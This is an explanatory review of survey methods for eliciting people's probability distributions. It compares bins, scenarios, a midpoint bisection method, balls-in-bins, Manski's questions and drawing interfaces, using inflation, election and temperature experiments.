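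With outliers given less weight, the average standard deviation was 4.0 percentage points with bins and 1.4 with scenarios. With ordinary averages the gap was smaller, 4.2 against 3.5, because some people chose extreme scenarios. For one household in ten, the scenarios implied average inflation of 34% or more.

The scenarios agreed better with the point forecasts. For each percentage point by which people's point forecasts differed, the means from their scenarios differed by 0.61 points on average and the means from their bins by only 0.11, partly because the open bin caps high forecasts. The bins caused fewer problems for unemployment, perhaps because they ran from under 4% to over 20% and covered more of the rates people had in mind. The values people considered possible in the two formats overlapped by nearly 60% on average for unemployment and by 35% for inflation.

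Boctor and colleagues lean towards scenarios, but these also have problems. Only 58% of households gave three separate inflation rates with some probability on each, and 26% in effect gave a single rate with no uncertainty.

### The midpoint method

Respondents can also set the range themselves and then compare parts of it instead of stating probabilities. Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, first ask respondents for the lowest and highest inflation they think possible over the next year. The computer cuts this range in two and asks which part is more likely to contain the actual rate. It moves the cut towards the likelier part and asks again, until the two parts should be about equally likely. The final cut is the median. The computer then splits each side of the median in the same way to find the quartiles.

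Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues give the example of a respondent whose range is 0 to 20%.

| Looking for | Lower part | Upper part | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0–10% | 10–20% | Upper |
| | 0–15% | 15–20% | Lower |
| | 0–12.5% | 12.5–20% | Lower |
| Lower quartile | 0–5.63% | 5.63–11.25% | Upper |
| | 0–8.44% | 8.44–11.25% | Lower |
| Upper quartile | 11.25–15.63% | 15.63–20% | Lower |
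| | 11.25–13.44% | 13.44–20% | Lower |

After the third answer, the next cut would be at 11.25%, less than 1.5 points from the previous one, so the computer stops and records 11.25% as the median. The quartiles come out at 7.03% and 12.34%. Each of the four intervals, 0 to 7.03%, 7.03 to 11.25%, 11.25 to 12.34% and 12.34 to 20%, has a probability of 25%, although the respondent has not had to state one. If the researcher spreads each 25% evenly within its interval, the mean is 10.2% and the standard deviation 4.9 points.

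Her answers show only that the median is between 10 and 12.5%, so the recorded figure of 11.25% could be wrong by up to 1.25 points, and any error carries over to the quartiles. Someone whose median is exactly 10% would have no preference on the first question, and if she picked the upper part, her median would also be recorded as 11.25%. In workshop slides on the method, Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann (2024) suggest adding an "equally likely" option for such cases and searching more finely for the median. They also warn that a very wide personal range can leave the outer intervals mostly empty, in which case spreading the probability evenly is wrong.

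Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues compared the method against bins in two online surveys. The British survey had 811 participants and ran in September 2023, when inflation was 6.3%. It included a version of the New York Fed's bins centered on each person's point forecast instead of zero. The American survey had 4,018 participants and ran in November 2024, when the latest inflation figure was 2.6%.

| | Midpoint method | Standard bins | Bins centred on own forecast |
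|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | | | |
| Average mean forecast | 6.2% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Average standard deviation | 1.46 | 3.78 | 3.14 |
| Probability of deflation | 1.4% and 2.8%* | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Correlation with point forecast | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| **US** | | | |
| Average mean forecast | 4.0% | 2.8% | – |
| Average standard deviation | 1.30 | 3.36 | – |
| Probability of deflation | 4% | 17% | – |
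| Correlation with point forecast | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |

\* Two versions of the method, one of which stopped after two comparisons for each quartile.

Some of these figures support the midpoint method less strongly than others. The average point forecast in the UK was 5.5%, closer to the mean from the standard bins than to the mean from the midpoint method. The US correlation of 0.20 is low largely because some people put probability in the most extreme deflation bin, and it rises to 0.6 without them. Answers given in bins centred on a person's forecast are also bound to agree with that forecast fairly well.

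The American survey also showed people figures calculated from their own answers, without telling them where the figures came from. About 60% agreed with their median after the midpoint method and 58% after the bins. Reactions differed more on the probability of deflation that their answers implied. After the bins, 46% agreed with it and 42% thought it should be lower. After the midpoint method, 56% agreed and 26% thought it should be higher. Only 11% had included any deflation in their personal range, so most of those who wanted a higher figure had just ruled deflation out.

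**Spending.** People who expect prices to rise have a reason to buy now, so higher expected inflation, if measured well, should make them more willing to spend. The researchers had shown professional forecasts to a random subset of participants, which shifted their expectations for reasons unrelated to their finances. They used these shifts to estimate how expected inflation affected whether people thought it was a good time to buy durable goods, property or a car. With the midpoint method, the effect was small and positive for all three. With the bins, it was significantly negative for property and not significant for the other two. The test assumes that the effect should be positive, which is debatable for property because people who expect inflation may also expect more expensive mortgages. The researchers also didn't check what people actually bought.

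A third study was run in the laboratory, with a task that didn't mention inflation. Participants saw 20 numbers drawn from a set of 100, some of them negative, and then gave a distribution for another draw. With the midpoint method, the mean was within a point of the true value and the standard deviation was very close to it. With the bins, the mean was more than a point too high and the standard deviation more than half a point too high. The true chance of a negative number was 21% in a symmetric set and 26% in a skewed one. With the bins, the typical answer was 11 percentage points too high for both sets. With the midpoint method, it was 3 percentage points too low for the symmetric set and almost 10 too low for the skewed one, apparently because people were reluctant to give a negative minimum.

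The low standard deviations in the surveys may be weaker evidence of people's certainty than they seem. The average range in the American survey was 1.8 to 7.0%, and probability spread evenly over that range has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, close to the reported 1.3. People answered only one comparison per quartile on average, and at least a tenth answered none because their range was already narrow enough. The standard deviation therefore depends heavily on the two ends of the range, which people tend to place too close together, as the experiments on ranges showed.

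British inflation in September 2024, a year after the UK survey, was 1.7%. At least half of the participants who used the midpoint method had given a minimum of 4% or more, which ruled out that figure. The outcome was about three standard deviations below the average mean from the midpoint method and less than one below the average from the standard bins. But inflation a year after the survey by Boctor and colleagues was 6.9%, and the scenarios gave closer forecasts than the bins. The standard bins pull forecasts towards zero, which makes them more accurate when inflation falls and less accurate when it rises, so neither outcome shows which method measures beliefs better.

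### Other ways to start from the respondent's own numbers

Centring the bins on the respondent's point forecast is the smallest change to the existing question. *Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a random 40% of the households in one wave of the Bundesbank's survey, when the average point forecast was about 7.7%. The share of people who used an open bin fell from 32% to 10%, and the share whose answers had more than one peak fell from 9% to 3%. The average mean forecast rose from 5.9% to 7.1%, and the average standard deviation fell from 2.0 to 1.4 points. The correlation between the mean and point forecasts rose from 0.29 to 0.93, or from 0.47 to 0.77 without the highest 1% of forecasts.

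Because of a coding error, the researchers could not analyse households that expected deflation, so the experiment does not show how the format works for them. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments in which moving the scale towards current expectations improved the answers, and centring it on each household's own forecast improved them most. The researcher still chooses the bin widths, however. In the British survey, bins centred on the person's forecast gave a standard deviation more than twice that of the midpoint method. People who had not mentioned deflation also saw deflation bins whenever their forecast was low.

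Lora Pavlova dropped the bins altogether. In a German survey published in 2025, she asked for the minimum, the maximum and the most likely rate of inflation and approximated each person's distribution from the three answers. Compared with the standard bins, average expected inflation was more than one percentage point higher and average uncertainty was 0.6 to 1 point lower. People also gave less probability to deflation. The question is shorter than the midpoint method, but the researcher has to choose the shape of the distribution between the three numbers.

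A method from Maastricht University lets respondents adjust a curve instead of filling in bins. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* (2025), a representative sample of Americans gave a minimum and maximum for inflation, then used two sliders to set the mean and variance of a beta curve between them. The curves had higher means and much smaller standard deviations than answers given in the New York Fed's bins, and they agreed better with people's point forecasts. Respondents also found the sliders easier and more engaging.

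All these methods give smaller standard deviations than the standard bins, which is an improvement if the bins add uncertainty that people don't feel. But most of them start by asking for a minimum and a maximum, so they could share the same overprecision. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

### The case for keeping fixed bins

Keeping the same bins lets researchers compare a survey's answers over time. The New York Fed's monthly answers go back to January 2014 and cover the periods before, during and after the surge in inflation. Replacing the bins would make it hard to tell a change in expectations from a change in the question, and the earlier answers couldn't be collected again with the new method. With fixed bins, respondents also all consider the same ranges, so a researcher can compare the probability that two groups give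 to inflation above 8% without fitting a distribution.

Looking only at changes over time would remove the bias only if the bias were constant. In the American experiment on scales, moving the centre by 4 points moved the average forecast by a little over one point. If people always report a figure a quarter of the way from their true forecast to the centre of the scale, and the centre is zero, a household that expects 2% reports 1.5% and one that expects 8% reports 6%. When expectations rise from 2 to 8%, the survey then shows a rise of 4.5 points instead of 6. If the centre were at 4%, the first household would report 2.5% and the second 7%, so the bias would raise the first forecast by half a point and lower the second by one point. In *Measuring inflation expectations*, the published version of the experiments, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn that the scale may also produce false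 changes in measured uncertainty.

Researchers usually keep an old series usable by fitting a curve to the answers. The beta curve can extend beyond 12% when someone uses the open bin, and it smooths over the unequal bin widths. But it is fitted to the probabilities that respondents typed, so it can't correct for those they entered only because they saw a bin. In the surveys by Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues, fitting curves to the bins gave almost the same results as the simpler calculation.

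Fixed bins are hardest to justify when inflation moves out of their range. In March 2022, the New York Fed's respondents put more than a fifth of their probability in the open-ended top bin, compared with an average of less than 7% between 2017 and 2019. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which surveys professional forecasters, has often added or removed bins in such periods, which created breaks in its series. Becker, Eife and colleagues (2023) found in *Households’ Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes* that keeping the old scale in Germany forced some households to give probabilities that contradicted their own point forecasts. When a survey changes its bins, it could randomly give some respondents the old scale and others the new one for a while, and use the difference between the two groups to link the old and new series.

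## Range questions and bins compared when the true distribution is known

Inflation surveys can't show which format measures beliefs best. Two experiments in which the true distribution was known provide better evidence, and their results conflict less than they seem to. In the first, people who placed balls in bins made less than half the error of people who answered direct questions. In the second, a best guess and a range did better than the balls. But the range questions in the first experiment were different from the one in the second, and the formats in the second were judged mainly by a single curve fitted to a whole group.

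### A hundred numbers from a bag

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, asked 619 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a huge bag of ping-pong balls numbered from 1 to 10. They then saw 100 numbers, one every 0.6 seconds, and said each one to themselves. Each person saw one of six distributions. In the symmetrical one, 5 and 6 appeared 23 times each, and 1 and 10 never appeared. In the most lopsided ones, 41 of the numbers were at one end of the scale. In a flat one, every number appeared ten times.

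Participants then imagined that the balls went back into the bag and someone drew again. One group forecast the next 100 balls by placing 100 markers in ten bins, one bin for each number, using a simplified version of the Distribution Builder. A second group pictured the new balls lined up from lowest to highest and typed the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th, which are quantile questions without the technical terms. A third group gave one value they were 90% certain the next ball would be at least, and another they were 90% certain it would be at most. Together these make an 80% range. The remaining two groups gave only the mean or the average.

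| | Balls in bins | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Quantiles wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error of one person's quantile | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Average error of a group's mean answer | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Share of draws inside 80% ranges | about 82% | 48% to 65% |

People who typed quantiles would have been more accurate, on average, if they had ignored the numbers on the screen and treated all ten values as equally common. Their seven answers would then have been 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10. Measured against the exact counts that Goldstein and Rothschild print for each distribution, those answers are wrong by 1.76 on average, compared with 2.09 for the answers people actually typed.

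Poor memory can't be the main reason the typed answers were less accurate, because the ball users had watched the same numbers. The typed answers were worst for the 100th ball, with four times the ball users' error, although that question only asks for the highest number likely to come up. Many participants probably misunderstood the task. Only about 40% gave seven answers that never went down from one ball to the next, although the balls were in ascending order by definition.

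When Goldstein and Rothschild kept only that 40%, individual errors were still 26% larger than those of the ball users, but the averages of the two groups were equally close to the truth. This comparison favors the direct questions, because it leaves out people who answered them in an impossible order but includes careless ball users, whether it uses all the ball users or a random 40% of them. It also rests on only about 50 people, or roughly eight for each distribution.

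The coverage figures depend on how the researchers scored the ranges, because on a scale of ten whole numbers a small step changes coverage a lot. In the symmetrical distribution, the values from 4 to 7 hold 80 of the 100 balls, those from 5 to 6 hold 46, and those from 3 to 8 hold 96. Goldstein and Rothschild scored leniently, treating each end of a range as the ball of that value nearest to the correct position. Under this rule, a range from 3 to 8 counts as 82%, because the last 3 is the 10th ball and the first 8 is the 91st, but a range from 5 to 6 still counts as 46%. The rule compensates for ranges that are one step too wide but not for ranges that are too narrow, so the ball users' ranges may have been wider than 82% suggests. The rule doesn't explain the gap between the formats, since it applied to all of them and the researchers found similar results with other rules.

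Both overprecision and confusion about the question made the typed ranges less accurate. The 65% figure excludes people whose lower end was above their upper end.

The researchers also showed each set of numbers in two different orders. Between the two orders, the typed quantiles differed by 1.2 units on average and the ball answers by 0.4. The researchers took this as a sign that direct questions are more open to irrelevant influences. But only about ten people answered each version. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 units, two groups of ten will differ by about 0.9 on average by chance alone, and with a standard deviation of 1.2, by about 0.4. Much of the apparent effect of order may therefore come from the greater noise in the typed answers.

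### Four imaginary elections

Leemann and colleagues borrowed the idea of flashing 100 draws but showed results of imaginary local elections, which could fall anywhere on a continuous scale. They drew the results from four beta distributions, a narrow and a wide one centred on 50% and a narrow and a wide one centred on 67%. About 3,600 Mechanical Turk workers took part in the experiments, around 3,000 of them in the main comparison of five formats. As attention checks, participants had to recall an organisation named in the introduction and the colours of the charts. In the main comparison, 1,811 people passed both checks.

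The formats were Manski's five questions, the three quartile questions with a check screen, a bins-and-balls task with 12 bins running from 25% to 85%, and two versions of a fixed-interval question. Both fixed-interval versions first asked for the most likely result. One then asked for the chances of a result below 40% and above 60%, and the other for the chances of a result below 45% and above 55%. For each format and distribution, the researchers fitted one beta curve to all the answers and measured its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

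The table gives the mean of each fitted curve, calculated from its two parameters, with the standard deviation in brackets, both in percentage points. The last column is the sum of the four divergences.

| Format | 50%, narrow | 50%, wide | 67%, narrow | 67%, wide | Summed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 50.0 (4.5) | 50.0 (6.4) | 66.7 (4.9) | 66.7 (7.0) | 0 |
| Manski's questions | 50.5 (5.1) | 51.2 (9.7) | 66.6 (6.1) | 64.3 (8.5) | 0.28 |
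| Quartiles | 50.3 (5.1) | 49.6 (5.4) | 64.0 (5.4) | 62.8 (5.1) | 0.65 |
| Bins and balls | 50.2 (5.9) | 50.1 (9.4) | 60.2 (7.2) | 61.6 (10.4) | 0.91 |
| Below 40%, above 60% | 50.3 (10.4) | 51.2 (11.8) | 65.7 (7.1) | 65.2 (15.6) | 1.31 |
| Below 45%, above 55% | 50.9 (8.3) | 50.4 (11.8) | 66.7 (12.1) | 63.7 (15.0) | 1.48 |

Manski's questions were the most accurate overall and were never far off. The fixed-interval questions got the centre about right but made people look much too unsure. In the narrow distribution around 50%, the true chance of a result below 40% is between 1 and 2%, but it is about 16% under the curve fitted to the first fixed-interval version. People find it hard to state such small chances. Even if they answered 10%, a normal curve centred on 50% would have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with the true 4.5.

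The quartile question looks better in the last column than it should. The standard deviation of its fitted curves stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 points for all four distributions, although the true figure was about 40% higher in the wide versions than in the narrow ones. The curves matched the truth where the true figure happened to be near 5, but the quartile answers barely differed between respondents who had seen more variable elections and those who had seen less variable ones. Answers to the balls and Manski's questions exaggerated the spread but did reflect that difference.

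The narrow distribution around 67% accounts for 0.50 of the balls' total divergence of 0.91. Without that distribution, the totals would be 0.42 for the balls, 0.52 for the quartiles and 0.23 for Manski's questions. Each of these figures is based on between 48 and 133 people, and Leemann and colleagues report no margins of error.

### How long the formats took

Respondents took a median of 170 seconds with Manski's questions, 200 with the quartiles, 199 with the balls, and 149 and 157 with the two fixed-interval versions. These times cover the entire survey, including an introduction and questions about the respondent, according to the appendix by Leemann and colleagues. They probably also include the animation, which lasted about 50 seconds. When the researchers used the same formats to ask about a real election, with no animation, the medians were 38 to 49 seconds shorter.

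Everything else was the same for everyone, so only the differences in time can be attributed to the formats. Balls took 29 seconds longer than Manski's questions, which took 13 to 21 seconds longer than the fixed-interval questions. In the real-election survey, the gap between balls and Manski's questions was 23 seconds.

The two fixed-interval versions were the quickest in both surveys, and the quartiles and balls were the slowest. None of the differences in time was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the formats take equally long. The test compared averages, and a few people who leave the page open while doing something else can hide a gap of half a minute.

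### Different range questions

Goldstein and Rothschild's direct questions fixed the probability, which people tend to ignore when they choose a range. They did not test anything like Manski's questions, where a range that is too narrow does little harm if the respondent then gives a high probability to results outside it. So the success of Manski's format doesn't contradict the failure of typed 80% ranges.

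Quantile questions are the only direct format that both experiments used, but the two versions differed. Goldstein and Rothschild asked for seven values with no check at the end. Leemann and colleagues asked for three, then showed people the four resulting intervals so that they could correct them. In a separate test without this check, the divergence rose from 0.01 to 0.07 for the narrow distribution around 50%, and from 0.13 to 0.98 for the narrow one around 67%. (The researchers' table calls these the wide distributions, but the figures with the check match their results for the narrow ones.) Without the check, the quartile question would have been one of the worst formats for the narrow distribution around 67%.

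### One person or a whole group

The ranking changes when the researchers fit a curve to each person separately. This table, based on the appendix by Leemann and colleagues, gives the median respondent's divergence.

| Format | 50%, narrow | 50%, wide | 67%, narrow | 67%, wide | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski's questions | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Bins and balls | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
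| Quartiles | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Below 40%, above 60% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Below 45%, above 55% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

For example, someone who reported the right spread for the narrow distribution around 50%, but put its centre 3.2 points too high or too low, would have a divergence of about 0.25.

For individuals, balls were clearly the most accurate format for both distributions around 50%, and they tied with Manski's questions for the wide distribution around 67%. They were more accurate than quartiles on three of the four distributions, even though the researchers had excluded people whose quartiles made no sense. In both experiments, then, individuals usually reported a distribution more accurately with balls than with quantile questions.

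The figures for the fixed-interval questions should be read with some caution. For the narrow distribution around 67%, both versions have a median of 0.96, and the reported spread between respondents is only 0.95 to 0.96. Different people's answers are unlikely to agree so closely, so the fitting program may have produced nearly the same curve for most of them.

The balls lose ground at group level partly because of how the researchers combined the answers. They in effect averaged probabilities for balls and fixed intervals, which adds the disagreement between people to the spread, but averaged values for quartiles and Manski's questions. When people's histograms are pooled,

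variance of the pooled distribution = average variance within people + variance of people's means

For the wide distribution around 50%, the pooled balls had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, compared with a true value of 6.4. The pooled figure would also be 9.4 if every respondent had reported the true standard deviation but their centres had varied with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, because 6.4² + 6.9² is about 9.4².

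Pooling doesn't explain everything, because Manski's questions gave a standard deviation of 9.7 points for the same distribution without pooling probabilities. Anyone could check its effect using the answers in *Replication data for: Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* (2020). They would calculate each ball user's quartiles, average them, and fit a curve to the averages exactly as the researchers did for the quartile question. If the balls then matched or beat Manski's questions around 50%, pooling would explain much of the ranking in the first table.

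### A curve centred on two thirds

Pooling can't explain the balls' worst result, since they also had a median divergence of 0.99 for individuals who saw the narrow distribution around 67%. Most of the error there is in the centre of the distribution. For two roughly normal curves,

divergence ≈ ln(s/σ) + (σ² + d²)/(2s²) − 1/2

where σ is the true standard deviation, s the reported one and d the distance between the two means. The pooled balls had s = 7.2 and d = 6.5, and the true σ was 4.9, which gives a divergence of about 0.5, as reported. With the centre in the right place (d = 0), it would have been about 0.1.

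The centre was also 5.1 points too low for the wide distribution, but this adds less to the divergence. A reported curve with the right spread but a centre 5 points off has a divergence of about 0.5 for the narrow distribution and about 0.26 for the wide one. An error of one bin therefore adds a lot to the divergence when the true distribution covers only a few bins.

These two distributions are almost symmetrical around their peaks, although Leemann and colleagues call them asymmetric. In the narrow one, the quartiles lie about 3.4 points below the median and 3.3 above it. This weakens their suggestion that the quartile question did worse here because respondents could no longer check that their quartiles were equally far from the median. The important difference seems to be that the results were off-centre on the scale and far from an even race.

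Respondents may have expected a close election, whatever they had just seen. The quartile answers also put the centre too close to 50%, at 64.0% and 62.8%, but the balls showed this bias most strongly. The middle of the bins was at 55%, and people favour the middle of a scale. People who start filling from the left may also leave too many balls in the low bins. Both tendencies would lower the centre for the distributions around 67%, but they would work in opposite directions for those around 50%, which could be why the balls got the centre right there. The published data can't separate these explanations, because every ball user had the same 12 bins.

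Some evidence suggests a general problem with lopsided pictures. In the first study by Hu and Simmons, the largest gap between a ball user's running total and the true one averaged 15 percentage points for a symmetrical distribution and 21 points for distributions that leaned either way. Their fourth study used bins of unequal width to make a skewed distribution look symmetrical on the screen and a symmetrical one look skewed. Whether balls or sliders did better depended more on how the distribution looked than on its true shape.

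The bins' coarseness probably mattered less than it might seem, even though three 5-point bins hold nearly nine tenths of the narrow distribution around 67%. Spreading each bin's balls evenly across it would add 5²/12, or about 2.1, to the variance, and raise the standard deviation only from 4.9 points to 5.1. The fitting method avoids this increase because it compares the number of balls in each bin with the curve's probability for the whole bin.

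Participants who saw vote shares may have found it harder to sort the results into bins, though. Those who watched the ping-pong balls only needed to remember that 7 came up often and 2 rarely, because each number had its own bin. Someone who saw 63%, 68% and 71% had to remember values that rarely repeated and find the right interval for each. Many people also have an idea of what a normal election looks like, whereas participants had no reason to expect any particular number from the bag. To test whether these differences explain the results, a researcher would have to show the same draws both as single digits and as vote shares, with one question format for everyone.

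### Fitted curves and dropped respondents

Leemann and colleagues drew the election results from beta distributions and fitted beta distributions to the answers. This helped the formats that ask for only a few numbers, because the fitted curve already had the right shape, and Manski's five numbers or the three quartiles only had to fix its position and width. A researcher asking Maria about inflation doesn't know the right family of curves.

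A correct shape was not enough, since the fixed-interval questions had the same advantage and finished last. The exact family also mattered little here, because all four true distributions were close to normal and most bell-shaped curves would have done about as well. Someone could check this by refitting the answers in the replication data with normal or triangular curves. The data can't show how well Manski's questions would work for the other kinds of distribution that Goldstein and Rothschild used. One of these is flat, so no value is most likely and Manski's first question has no correct answer. Leemann and colleagues assume throughout that beliefs have a single peak, and they suggest using balls when people may have more than one peak in mind.

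The researchers also kept only people who passed the attention checks, about 60% of the total, whereas Goldstein and Rothschild left nobody out of their main results. This difference doesn't explain the conflict, because the order didn't change when everyone was included. The summed divergences were then 0.32 for Manski's questions, 0.71 for quartiles, 1.01 for balls, and 1.60 and 2.16 for the two fixed-interval versions.

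Splitting the sample by interest in politics made more difference. With the quartile question, the average divergence was 0.12 among people who were less than very interested and 0.83 among those who said they were very interested. With Manski's questions it was 0.07 and 0.09, and with balls 0.24 and 0.20. Most of the high divergence with the quartile question came from very interested people who saw the wide distribution around 67%. Their quartiles implied a standard deviation of about 3 points, when the true figure was 7. They were part of a group of only 65, so the result may not mean much about political interest, but it shows how far a few people's answers can move these averages.

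### The 2020 election survey

Leemann and colleagues asked 500 Mechanical Turk workers about Trump's share of the 2020 vote, but had no true distribution to compare with the answers. The average forecast was 42% with balls and between 47% and 49% with the other formats. Trump won 46.8%. A single election can't show which format measured beliefs best, but the low average for balls is another sign that the position of histograms made with balls can shift. Democrats who used balls expected only 37%, compared with 44% for Democrats who answered Manski's questions.

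Manski's questions gave the smallest standard deviation, 5.4 points, followed by quartiles at 7.5, balls at 13.1 and the fixed-interval questions at 16.3 and 17.9. Only the last three, which the researchers considered implausibly large, include disagreement between respondents, and people disagree a lot in an American election.

With Manski's format, for example, pooling equally large groups of Democrats (mean 44.1%, standard deviation 4.7 points) and Republicans (52.3% and 8.1) would give a distribution with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, well above the 5.4 reported for the whole sample. Party differences explain only part of the gap between the formats, because the curves fitted to the balls had standard deviations of 11 to 13 points even within each party. A researcher would need the individual histograms to find out how unsure the typical ball user was.

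### A comparison with no clear winner

*A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* reports an experiment in which 800 Mechanical Turk workers each used one of four formats, and no format did consistently better than the others. One group gave a best guess and then the chance that the truth lay within a quarter of it on either side, for example between 15% and 25% for someone who guessed 20%. Another placed 100 balls in 20 bins covering 0 to 100%. The other two groups gave five possible values one at a time, one group by typing and the other by clicking on icons, and rated their confidence in each. This sample-by-sample format is based on the idea that people may have a few examples in mind rather than a complete distribution.

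The researchers asked people for their beliefs, showed them a survey result, and asked again. They then compared the second answer with the true distribution, which they calculated from the first answer and the survey result using the rules of probability. Suppose someone's first answer was equivalent to having met 10 women in the technology industry whose work often suffered because of their mental health and 20 whose work did not. If a survey of 158 women then found 27 who said it did and 131 who said it did not, the person's new belief should be equivalent to having met 37 and 151 such women, with a mean of about 20%.

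This is a weaker test of formats than comparing answers with a known distribution, because the target comes from the person's first answer in the same format. A format that distorts the first answer therefore also moves the target. The researchers noticed only small differences between formats. Errors varied a little less from person to person among people who used balls, but their second answers tended to be slightly further from the target.

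The size of the survey mattered far more than the format. Some participants saw a result based on 750,000 residents of assisted-living centres, which should have left them almost no doubt about the share with dementia. Yet they typically answered with as much uncertainty as if the survey had covered only about 50 people. Those who saw the survey of 158 typically answered as if it had covered about 40.

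Of the 200 ball users, 110 built a nearly symmetrical heap across more than three bins. That is reasonable after a survey of 158 people, which leaves uncertainty spanning three or four bins, but after a survey of 750,000 nearly all the balls belong in one bin. The researchers suspect that people followed a rule of thumb that a distribution should be centred and spread over several bins. If so, showing people a row of empty bins can make them appear unsure when they aren't.

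## Time, effort and payment

In the experiments by Leemann and colleagues, people who used balls took about half a minute longer than people who answered Manski's questions. A survey's completion times can't show whether respondents spent the extra time thinking about vote shares or prices, which would make it worthwhile, or struggling with the screen.

### Copying a picture against the clock

In June 2022, Crosetto and De Haan showed histograms to 372 American workers on Mechanical Turk and asked them to copy each one while it stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to come up with a distribution themselves. Each participant used one of four interfaces. In Click-and-Drag, which the researchers designed, a click creates a point, the computer joins the points with straight lines, and the lines set the heights of the bins below. A second group had one slider per bin, and a third typed a number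 for each bin. The fourth group had a ready-made bell curve with three handles for shifting, widening and skewing it, similar to a tool on the forecasting site Metaculus. The computer rescaled every answer to 100%, so participants didn't have to make the numbers add up.

Each person copied 24 histograms, which came in four shapes, each with 7, 15 or 30 bins. People had either 45 or 15 seconds per screen and could not move on early. A perfect copy earned 20 cents. Accuracy was 100 minus the total absolute difference between copy and original, in percentage points, so an accuracy of 80% means that 10 balls in 100 are in the wrong bins.

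Average accuracy never got much above 80%, even on the easiest screens. When Hu and Simmons's participants reproduced distributions from memory, they misplaced about 10 balls in 50, twice the share misplaced on those screens. Clumsy data entry could therefore explain a good part of the error in known-distribution tests, though the tasks differ too much to estimate how much.

Payment depended directly on accuracy, so the average payments show how the interfaces ranked. The last column gives each average as a share of the $4.80 maximum, assuming the averages are in dollars and exclude the fixed participation fee.

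| Interface | People | Average payment | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-and-Drag | 95 | 2.92 | 61% |
| Sliders | 91 | 2.35 | 49% |
| Three-handle curve | 95 | 2.23 | 46% |
| Typed numbers | 91 | 2.17 | 45% |

Much of Click-and-Drag's lead comes from how little time the other methods leave for each bar. A slider user has more than six seconds per bar with 7 bins and 45 seconds, but only half a second with 30 bins and 15 seconds. A Click-and-Drag user can sketch the outline with a few points however many bins there are. Sliders and typing therefore lost more accuracy than Click-and-Drag when the time fell to 15 seconds and when the number of bins rose. Sliders lost 0.39 standard deviations more than Click-and-Drag when the bins increased from 7 to 15, and 0.70 more when they increased from 15 to 30. The three-handle curve lost the least accuracy both with less time and with more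 bins, but its starting shape was already partly right.

The 15-second screens always came after the 45-second ones, so people had practised by then. The measured loss from having less time may therefore be smaller than the true loss.

The difference was largest at the start. Five seconds into the 15-second screens, Click-and-Drag users were about 20% accurate, while people who used sliders or typed their answers were about 3% accurate. Part of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. When someone has set only one of the 15 bars, rescaling puts 100% of the probability in that bin, which is far from the target even if the bar is the right height. A half-finished line in Click-and-Drag already has roughly the right shape.

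The shape of the histogram mattered as well. This table gives Click-and-Drag's lead in standard deviations of accuracy.

| Shape to copy | Lead over sliders | Lead over typing |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, one peak | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Skewed, one peak | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Two peaks | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Two peaks with random bumps | No clear difference | 0.13 |

Click-and-Drag's advantage almost disappears for distributions that need a full histogram, because a few straight lines can trace a single hump but not an irregular outline. The commuter would gain little from it if she wanted to show two piles of journeys, one with a rail strike and one without.

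### Giving up

Crosetto and De Haan counted a person as having given up on a screen if the copy improved by less than 5 points. Nearly half of the Click-and-Drag users never gave up, and most of the others gave up on one to three screens. Slider users gave up more often, and people who typed their answers more often still, mainly on screens with 15 or 30 bins. With the three-handle curve, 98% of people gave up on more than three of the 24 screens. That figure probably exaggerates their frustration, because someone who starts with a bell curve has less room to improve and earns money without doing anything.

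When the researchers kept only people who had given up on three screens or fewer, Click-and-Drag's lead over sliders hardly changed, from 0.41 to 0.40 standard deviations, but its lead over typing fell from 0.59 to 0.32. So sliders are slower even for people who keep trying, while almost half of typing's disadvantage comes from people giving up.

### Forecasting a temperature

The same participants then forecast the highest temperature in New York City on July 4, 2022, which was two weeks away, and on July 4, 2042. They used the interface they had practised, with 31 bins covering 60 to 120°F, and received no payment for accuracy. The actual high in 2022 was 85°F.

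| Interface | Left the question untouched | Put everything in one bin | Average chance given to the correct bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-and-Drag | 3% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Sliders | 4% | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| Typed numbers | 14% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Three-handle curve | 20% | 0% | 4.5% |

Every group put slightly more in the correct bin than the 3.2% it would have received if all 31 bins had been given the same share. Few people can be sure of a temperature to within two degrees a fortnight ahead, so a respondent who put everything in one bin more likely moved one slider and stopped than felt certain. Taken literally, these answers would mean that about one person in twelve was certain.

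The slider users' average forecast was right and the typists' was close, while the Click-and-Drag users guessed too high. But the Click-and-Drag users scored best when the researchers applied proper scoring rules to each person's answer. The slider users and typists made large errors in both directions, which cancelled out in the average. Sliders would have worked here for a survey that needed only the average, but not for one that needed each person's uncertainty.

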